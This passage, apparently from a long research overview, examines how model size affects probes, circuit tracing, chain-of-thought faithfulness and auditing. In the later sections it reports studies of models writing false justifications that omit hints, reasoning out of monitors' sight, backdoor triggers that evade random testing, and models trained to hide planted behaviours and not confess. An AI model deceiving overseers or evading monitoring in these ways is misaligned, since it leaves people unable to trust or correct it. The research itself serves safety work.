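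Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their training text, their tokens and how their developers trained them. He asked the Qwen models for facts in a question-and-answer format but gave the Pythia models plain sentences to complete. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, someone would have to train matched models with and without it.

Comparisons within a family show the effect of size better because they avoid most of these problems. On this task, the number of heads that matter grows, but much more slowly than the model. Between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, the count for repeated sequences rose from 22 to 28, or 27%, while the total number of heads rose 2.7-fold and the number of parameters almost fivefold. Qwen's count rose from two to six and then stayed there as the model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

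The results for facts are less consistent. On facts that every Pythia model knew, the count rose from 50 to 93 between the two larger models. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, including harder ones, the count fell from 36 to 4. The choice of facts therefore reversed the apparent effect of size. Even a low count only shows where to look for a mechanism, without describing what happens there.

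All the models of known size in these experiments are dense, and the largest, Chinchilla, has a fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Patching is more complicated in a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3 because changing one head's output can change which experts the router selects in later layers. The original and patched runs may then use different parameters. Researchers can keep the experts the same in both runs, but then they miss any effect the head has through the router.

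## What becomes easier to read in larger models

Probes have a much narrower purpose than circuit tracing, since each one detects a single chosen property in a model's activations, such as whether the statement being processed is false. They have worked better on larger language models, over a nearly 150-fold range of sizes. Models that one company trained around labelled concepts show a similar trend. In vision models, however, single units were no easier to interpret when the model was larger.

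### How a probe works

The simplest probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. To build one that detects false statements, a researcher runs the model on many statements whose truth is known and saves the activations at one layer for the last token of each. In Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 3,584 numbers per statement. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model, until false statements tend to score high and true ones low. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that weren't used in training.

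The probe should give false statements higher scores than true ones. To measure its error, the researcher pairs every false test statement with every true one and finds the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher. Suppose two false statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.1. One of the four pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the error is 0.25. A perfect probe has an error of 0, and guessing gives 0.5. The error equals 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order.

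### Probes on 20 language models

Developers use probes to monitor models because probes add very little computation to each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probe error changes with model size and the number of labelled examples. Most public safety datasets were too easy for this measurement. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did well above chance on all 14 datasets that Wu and Wei could check.

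They therefore built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" is false. The test statements cover different kinds of fact from the training statements, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which birthplaces sound plausible.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and 1 million labels, and tested each probe on 36,000 examples. Their main probe reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score. The table gives its results for the Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The last two columns give the number of labels needed to reduce the error to 0.15.

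| Task | What the probe has to detect | Error multiplier per doubling of size | Labels, 0.5 billion | Labels, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | 0.86 | not reached | 790 |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user's false claim | 0.75 | 210,000 | 440 |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks a given rule | 0.89 | not reached | 2,800 |
| General harm | A harmful request | 0.75 | 3,200 | 36 |
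| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside text meant to get round a model's safeguards | 0.87 | not reached | 1,400 |
| Prompt injection | A harmful instruction inside data, such as an email | 0.88 | 30,000 | 79 |

With a million labels, the error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. With N as the number of parameters in billions, it followed

lowest error ≈ 0.15 × N^−0.22

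Each doubling of model size removes about 14% of the error, so halving the error takes a model more than 20 times as large. However, the error rose slightly between one pair of neighbouring sizes.

With fewer labels the error is higher, and it approaches this floor as labels are added:

error ≈ floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + labels × √N)

For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the floor is about 0.095. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 3,400 / 31,000, or about 0.11, and the predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or about 0.14. The smallest model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance from guessing to its floor, and the largest needed 240. The models in between don't follow the formula closely. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 975 labels and the 7-billion-parameter model needed 2,100, although the formula predicts that the larger one needs fewer.

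A larger model also gives the probe more weights to set. The main probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. More weights usually take more labels to fit, but the probe needed fewer labels on larger models. One possible reason is that larger models have wider rows of activations, which leave more room to keep features apart and so reduce superposition. Wu and Wei found that a model's width predicted the error about as well as its parameter count did. Since width and parameter count rise together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

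The error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, but at very different rates. On true and false statements, doubling the model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Two of the families have only two or three sizes, so their rates are uncertain. Formulas fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the error of the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This accuracy is useful for planning, but 0.02 is more than a third of the total error for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

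Mixture-of-experts models are harder to place on these curves. Wu and Wei tried the simpler last-token probe on five of them, two of which have dense relatives. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 34.7 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters, had an error of 0.044. The trend among its dense relatives gives 0.028 at the total size and 0.089 at the active size, so its error matched that of a dense model with about 13 billion parameters. The error of Gemma-4 26B-A4B matched that of a dense model with about 15 billion. By ratio, both equivalent sizes are closer to the total parameter count than to the active count. But two models are too few to establish a rule, and the Qwen3.5 trend rests on dense models with at most 9 billion parameters.

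### Does a larger model only know more?

Error could be lower in larger models only because they store more facts, even if those facts are no easier to read. Total parameter count predicts how many obscure facts a model can recall, and many of the test statements concern little-known people and places. If a model never learned which force Darnell served in, no probe can determine from its activations whether the statement is true.

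The sycophancy task partly answers this objection. For that task, Wu and Wei kept only facts for which a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters had accepted the true version and rejected the false one. Larger models should know these facts too, yet the error still fell by a quarter with each doubling, faster than on the full set. However, the filter is weak. About one fact in eight passed it, while one in four would pass if the model answered yes or no at random. The small model may therefore have guessed correctly on some of the remaining facts, and larger models could still know more of them.

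The error also fell on the tasks about harmful requests, which depend less on recall. But a larger model may be better at recognising harm. A probe's score depends both on what the model has computed and on how easily a weighted sum can extract it. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing the probe's results with the model's own answers. If a small model answered correctly and a probe on its activations failed, the information would be present but hard to read.

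Longer training lowers the probe's error even when model size stays the same. In OLMo-3 7B, an open-weight model whose developers released versions from different stages of training, the last-token probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.111 in the finished model. The 32-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.177 after 15,000 steps, which is worse than the finished 7B model. At least part of the improvement in probes therefore comes from what a model has learned, so the improvement seen across finished models can't all be attributed to parameter count.

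### Detecting a property does not explain an answer

Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can detect a property with perfect accuracy even if the model ignores that property. In the loan example, a model judged pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's religion. Because the applications mention religion, a probe could probably detect it in every case, whether or not it affected the model's decisions.

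The design of the six datasets shows this gap. In the jailbreak and prompt-injection tasks, every example ends with the same refusal, whether or not the request was harmful. In the sycophancy task, the researchers also supplied the assistant's agreement as a fixed sentence. The probe learns to recognise text in which someone agrees with a false claim. It doesn't learn to recognise a model that is about to give in to a user, although the two may produce similar activations.

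To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output, as in circuit tracing. A probe also detects only the properties its builders thought to label. It can help monitor a model for a known danger, and may do so better in a larger model, but it can't list everything that affected a decision.

### Models trained around labelled concepts

Guide Labs tries to ensure that its models use the concepts present in them by making those concepts part of the calculation. The extra module in its models splits each token's row into labelled concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder. It gives each of the more than 33,000 labelled concepts a strength between 0 and 1, multiplies each strength by that concept's direction, and adds up the results. It does the same for the discovered concepts, of which there are about three times as many.

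The final scoring step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 5, with 3 points from labelled concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If the labelled concept "football" supplies 2 of those 3 points, it raised the score by exactly 2. A probe can't provide this number because the probe is not part of the model.

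The labels come from another model that Guide Labs trained to mark which concepts occur in each of about 11 billion passages of the training text. People did not check most of these labels, but they did rate how well a sample of the concept names fit the words most typical of each concept. They gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

### What improved with size and what with training text

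All four of Guide Labs' scores improved as training compute rose over three orders of magnitude, but the company's earlier tests had suggested that size had a narrower effect. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), the module detected concepts about equally well in models of three sizes, and only the separation between its parts improved. In the company's 2026 results, which use a different measure of detection, both detection and separation improved. The table compares forecasts based on training compute in the smaller models with the results for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to fill in hidden tokens.

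| Property | Measure | Improved mainly with | Forecast at 8 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Error in predicting a passage's concepts (lower is better) | Parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Separation | Overlap between labelled and discovered parts (lower is better) | Parameters | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Contribution | Share of a token's score that comes from concepts | Both | 0.915 | 0.876 |
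| Match with labels | Rating from 1 to 5 of how well the tokens a concept favours fit its name | Training text | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room to keep concepts separate, and that training on more text makes each concept's meaning clearer. If so, developers with a fixed compute budget who train a larger model on less text would get concepts that are more cleanly separated but match their names less well.

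The separation result also depended on how Guide Labs trained the model, so larger size evidently doesn't guarantee separation. Madsen and colleagues report that the overlap stayed low for most of Steerling-8B's main training run, then rose sharply in the last third and peaked at about 2.7. They attribute the rise to two changes in the training schedule, which hid more of the text's tokens from the model and made it rely more often on its own concept predictions instead of the supplied labels. The results from the small models gave no sign of this rise, which may partly explain why the formula with separate terms for parameters and text forecast much better separation than Steerling-8B achieved.

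The module also makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, which may make the trend look steeper than it is.

The measures apply only to models with Guide Labs' own module, so nobody can use them to compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary language model. The contribution figure of 0.876 includes the discovered concepts, which have no human labels, so it doesn't mean that people can put 88% of a prediction into words. A labelled concept may also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, whose contribution would be numerically correct but misleading to a reader. The layers before the module work as they do in any transformer, so the split shows which concepts raised a token's score but not how the model computed which concepts applied.

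Guide Labs tested whether the named concepts could be used to control the output. It added concept directions to the activations of a late version of Steerling-8B from the main training run and had a language model rate the resulting text. On a scale from 0 to 2, steered text scored 1.07 for expressing the intended concept, compared with 0.91 when the prompt described the concept instead. But the quality of the steered text was much lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributes both problems to the lack of steering during training, and added a steering phase after the main run.

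### What people see in vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* directly tests whether a person can understand an arbitrary part of an ordinary network, which neither probes nor the Guide Labs measures show. The researchers picked units (single neurons or channels) at random from nine image models, 84 from most of them. For each unit, they showed people nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participants then had to choose which of two new images activated the unit more. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

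More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, and about 30 people judged each unit. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. The scores for photographs barely varied between models, and none scored higher than GoogLeNet, although the researchers had thought that size might help because a larger network can give more features their own units. Accuracy at classifying images varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, so more accurate models were not noticeably easier to interpret.

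People did worse when the researchers replaced the photographs with artificial images designed to activate a unit strongly, and their scores tended to be lower for the more accurate models. The method for making these images may partly explain the lower scores, because it was developed mostly on GoogLeNet, though the team adjusted it for each model to make the comparison fairer.

The result is consistent with Cammarata's later finding that versions of InceptionV1 were readable at every size. It is based on testable predictions rather than one researcher's judgement.

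The vision study and the probe results test different things, so they don't contradict each other. A probe can combine thousands of activations to find a property chosen in advance, while the people in the vision study had to work out what a randomly chosen unit responded to. A property could become easier to extract from a whole layer without any single unit becoming easier to interpret. The model sizes also don't overlap, since the largest vision model in the study has less than a fifth as many parameters as the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

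## Whether a larger model's written reasoning explains its answers

Most people who want to know why a model gave an answer read its written chain of thought. Unlike probing or circuit analysis, this doesn't require access to the model's activations. But the text explains the answer well only if it accurately reflects what produced it. In the best-known experiment on size, models above 13 billion parameters mostly relied less on what they wrote, probably because they could often answer the questions without it. Later tests on models trained to reason at length found large differences between models, but didn't isolate the effect of size.

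### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably made no difference to the answer.

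In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the population own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the written steps.

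The table shows the results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns are averages over the places where the team cut the reasoning or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
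| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model would nearly always have given the same answers to the school science questions, whatever reasoning it wrote. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but rarely improved the overall score, so accuracy gains are a poor measure of how much a model uses its reasoning.

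Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helped the model in ways the text didn't show. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, so the extra tokens alone were no help. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that the model had not encoded information in its choice of words. These tests rule out particular ways for reasoning to be unfaithful, but they can't establish that it is faithful, because the researchers had no independent account of how the model reached its answers.

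### What happened in larger models

Lanham and colleagues compared models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters by measuring how often each gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, a simpler test that takes less computation. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on six of the eight question sets, and more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from written reasoning, and the researchers suspected that these models weren't capable enough to use it.

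The team then tested the models on addition problems, controlling the difficulty by changing how many numbers the model had to add and how many digits each had. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning at every level of difficulty, and models of every size were more likely to do so on easier problems. The decline in reliance on written reasoning therefore seems to depend on how hard a problem is for a given model. A large model adding sixteen three-digit numbers could depend on its written steps as much as a smaller model adding four.

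### The accuracy objection

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open-weight models. They noticed that weak models often favour a particular letter. A model that picks "A" for every question gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so looks unfaithful, though it is simply guessing. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, measured how often the model chose the same letter as before, and divided:

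corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

Suppose two models each keep their answer on 90% of questions with four options. The weaker model favours one letter and picks it again 90% of the time after the options are shuffled, so its corrected score is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The stronger model picks the correct option wherever it appears, so its letter stays the same only about 25% of the time and its score is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. Because a lower score indicates greater faithfulness, the correction makes the weaker model look much more faithful than the stronger one.

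Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected scores, and Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure reveals too little about faithfulness itself. They think it is wrong to call a model's reasoning less faithful just because the model is right more often. But the example shows that part of the correlation comes from the correction, because dividing by the second share raises the score of any model that knows the answers. Accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the uncorrected scores.

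The trend with size persisted in one family, Llama 2, which has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models in this family relied less on their reasoning, on both measures. Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied on it most at about 1 billion, but this pattern became much weaker after the correction. The third family showed no particular trend until the researchers added a larger, related model. There is thus no special threshold at 13 billion parameters.

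On questions of fixed difficulty, a more capable model often doesn't need its written steps. This makes the steps less reliable as evidence of how it got the answer, but it doesn't make them false. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 can still write out a correct calculation. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be faithful. People also give better models harder problems, so the share of answers that depend on written reasoning doesn't necessarily fall in actual use.

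### Do models mention the hints they use?

In another test, researchers give the model a reason for its answer that they control. They ask a question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether the remark appears in its written reasoning. If a hint changes 200 answers and appears in the reasoning for 50 of them, the model's mention rate is 25%.

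Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test Anthropic published in April 2025 of how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 mentioned a hint they had been given. Both are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time. In a related experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and left out the hint.

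*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied with the kind of hint, at 53.9% for hints based on a user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

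These figures don't show an effect of size. The 12 models come from nine families that differ in design and training. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale both descend from DeepSeek V3 and have about the same number of parameters, but R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and Speciale scored 89.9% in Young's. Size can't account for that gap, which may not reflect a real improvement because the tests used different questions and hints.

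The effect of size would be hard to measure with the hint test, even within one model family. The test counts only questions on which the hint changed the answer. A strong model is likely to switch mainly on questions it finds difficult, while a weak one also switches on easy ones, so their rates are measured on different sets of questions. Some switches may also happen by chance, if a model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the model to mention.

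In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object to treating written reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that influenced the answer. A hint can influence the written steps, and those steps can then produce the answer, without the model naming the hint. For example, a model told that the user favours C might write about the strengths of C and choose it because of them. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted over half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. The models in the study had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the proportion could be different for larger ones.

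Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The four sentences explain how the model got from its arguments to C, but not why it looked for arguments for C. A loan applicant rejected because of their religion would want to know why the model looked for arguments for rejecting them.

Studies using other measures also disagree about how size affects faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found larger models generally more faithful, contrary to Lanham and colleagues. It also cites several studies in which reasoning models were more faithful than other models, so training may matter at least as much as size.

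### Reasoning without writing

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token. Writing out intermediate results allows more steps, because the model can read those results and continue from them. A model with more layers can carry out more steps before it has to write anything. But the number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. The largest GPT-3 model has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest but only eight times as many layers.

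OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that, among models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, those whose base models have lower perplexity can solve harder problems without written reasoning. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that this loss, measured on the company's main test text, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to over 45%.

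draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to reason unwritten. Neither result isolates size, because developers can lower perplexity by adding parameters, using more text or training more efficiently. If the relationship held for Chinchilla and the much larger Gopher, Chinchilla would be the better one at reasoning without writing, because its predicted loss is lower.

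Outsiders also can't separate the causes in OpenAI's recent models, because the company doesn't disclose their sizes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity, and attributes GPT-4.5's advantage over its predecessors to its size. GPT-5.5 may have reached a similar perplexity with fewer parameters or with more.

Changes to a model's design can also increase unwritten reasoning. OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. draganover cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. Looping gives a model more steps of computation per token without adding parameters. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks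 Security Concerns* reports that the technique makes less of the model's reasoning visible.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best models tested before it solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. By the logic of the addition experiment, the range of questions for which a model doesn't need its written steps has grown.

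A shorter or missing chain of thought doesn't always leave an investigator worse off. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried to detect when a model had relied on a hint, comparing models that reason in words with models that reason partly or wholly in their activations. Success depended less on whether the reasoning was written than on the task and on how much access they had to the model's internals, access that users who see only text don't have.

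### Size and the usefulness of the text

A model may be able to control what goes into its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their chains of thought. In two families of open-weight models, larger models were somewhat better at this, though the advantage tapered off, and more training after the base stage reduced the ability. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, can increase this ability. The findings on training may differ because the two studies used different models and training. Neither study shows that models use this control to hide anything in ordinary use.

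Developers can also train models to produce more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for preserving information about the output that follows. On three safety tests, the method made ordinary models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning. It also largely repaired models whose reasoning had become uninformative.

A smaller model's reasoning may also be easier to follow than that of an equally capable larger model. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought usually reveal more about a model's behaviour. A relatively small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, according to the Russian business outlet Инк's account of OpenAI's work. But the smaller model needs more computation to give the same answer.

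## Auditing models with trillions of parameters

How much a model's size matters to an auditor depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it allows | What grows with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input | Test questions, attempts to provoke failures | The cost of each answer |
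| White-box | Weights, activations, further training | Probes, circuit tracing, stronger attacks | Memory, and the number of parts to describe |
| Outside-the-box | Training text, code, documents, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built the model | Usually the amount of training text |

One intermediate arrangement is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on a model but not copy its parameters. The developer keeps its trade secrets, and the auditors don't need their own hardware.

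### Testing by queries

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the requests people send it, and an auditor draws n of those requests at random. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general,

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials

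The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 trials is still below 0.16%.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. A larger model costs more to run, but the amounts are small. At the $10 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $30, not counting the prompts or the work of judging the answers. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes 3 million answers, which cost $30,000. An auditor may well need a bound that low, because a service that answers 100 million requests a day could fail almost 100,000 times a day and still have a failure rate below 0.1%.

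Capability matters more than size here, because a more capable model can do more things that need testing. An auditor can score one random sample of ordinary requests for many kinds of failure at once. But some failures arise only in unusual situations, such as when a model finds a password while repairing a program, and each situation needs its own trials. Running 3,000 trials for each of 1,000 such situations takes 3 million trials. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 bounds hold at once, the auditor needs about 9,900 trials per situation, or 9.9 million in total. The trials also get longer. If an agent writes a million tokens per task, 3,000 trials cost $30,000 instead of $30.

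The bound also applies only to requests like the ones the auditor drew. Suppose someone trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular sequence of five tokens. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences, and random testing will almost certainly miss the right one. The auditor's statement about the failure rate would be true, but anyone who knew the sequence could still make the model fail every time. Casper and colleagues cite such backdoors as an example of what query-only audits miss. They add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, and that an auditor who sees only outputs can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from a filter around it.

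*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Its main reasons are that queries give concrete evidence about the actual system, that they work whatever is inside it, and that auditors can query an AI system as many times as they like, unlike most things people audit. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, since queries are enough to test loan decisions for religious bias but may not be enough to find a deliberately hidden behaviour.

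### What it takes to load Kimi K3

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits each plus a little for the four-bit format's scaling factors. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot used the four-bit format during the later stages of training, so an auditor who loads the four-bit version is examining the model as people use it rather than a degraded copy.

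Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five chips have 1.44 terabytes, slightly too little for the four-bit version once the scaling factors are counted. A standard server with eight chips has 2.3 terabytes, which is enough, and Dell lists one of its B300 servers as suitable for the model. The 16-bit version needs at least 20 chips, which in practice means three servers. Training the model further takes much more memory, because a common training method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter it adjusts.

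The table's costs for these options are based on a guess of $6 per chip per hour, twice the rate Erdil assumed for the older H200.

| Task | Memory for parameters | B300 chips | Rent for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the four-bit version | 1.4 terabytes | 8 | $8,000 |
| Running the 16-bit version | 5.6 terabytes | 24 | $24,000 |
| Adjusting every parameter | 44.8 terabytes | 160 | $161,000 |

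A university group or a small non-profit could afford the first two for a few weeks. The third is realistic mainly for companies, governments and well-funded institutes, although auditors can avoid most of the cost by training only a small set of added weights. Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to train a model further because this can reveal harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally show.

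A model's parameter count matters less once it is running, because the amount of data to record for each token depends on the number of layers and their width. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and a width of 7,168, so saving a token's row of numbers after every layer means storing 667,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. GPT-3 has a sixteenth as many parameters, but it is wider and has three more layers, so it needs 2.4 megabytes per token. A probe that reads these rows is therefore no harder to build for Kimi K3 than for GPT-3.

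Kimi K3's experts contain 253 million neurons, not counting the two shared experts in each layer, while GPT-3's feed-forward blocks contain 4.7 million. If an AI agent could describe a neuron for one cent, describing them all would cost $2.5 million for Kimi K3 and $47,000 for GPT-3. But any one token passes through only about 4.5 million of Kimi K3's neurons, so describing just those would cost no more than describing all of GPT-3's.

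For closed models, hardware isn't the obstacle, since the developer already has it. The auditor needs permission.

### Does access to the inside help?

The most direct way to test auditing tools is to plant a behaviour in a model and see which tools help an auditor find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave four models per behaviour.

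The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target as a user would, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched. The team ran the audit 16 times for each target and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses activations | Success |
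|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | no | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the target to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the target to write the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the target's answers | no | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | no | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to activations | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the target's responses to the auditor together. When the auditor had to use the same techniques without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone. These tools are not quite black-box, because they need a service that accepts text outside the usual chat format or lets the user write the start of an answer, and not every developer offers that.

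Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder suppression. The rate stayed at about 34% on models trained with conversations and the same suppression. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of target model. With the stronger suppression, the tools that had helped on easier targets often made the auditor do worse.

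Sheshadri and colleagues found that part of the problem was the auditor, which sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced. In some cases it rarely called the tool, in others it couldn't pick out the relevant results from the noise, and in others it had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might get more out of the activations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that prompting tools work than that access to a model's internals doesn't help.

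All 56 targets have essentially the same number of parameters, but the auditor's results varied widely. With the best tool, the auditor found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on document-trained models. On conversation-trained models with the stronger suppression, the tool's advantage over plain chat largely disappeared. How a developer trained a model can therefore matter a great deal to an auditor, and this can't be inferred from the parameter count. Whether size also matters is an open question, since Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as these targets. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would allow a comparison with smaller models.

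The task was easier than a real audit in one important way. The auditor could rely on every target having something to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and a list of ten suspicions, most of them false, is hard to act on.

### Documents about training

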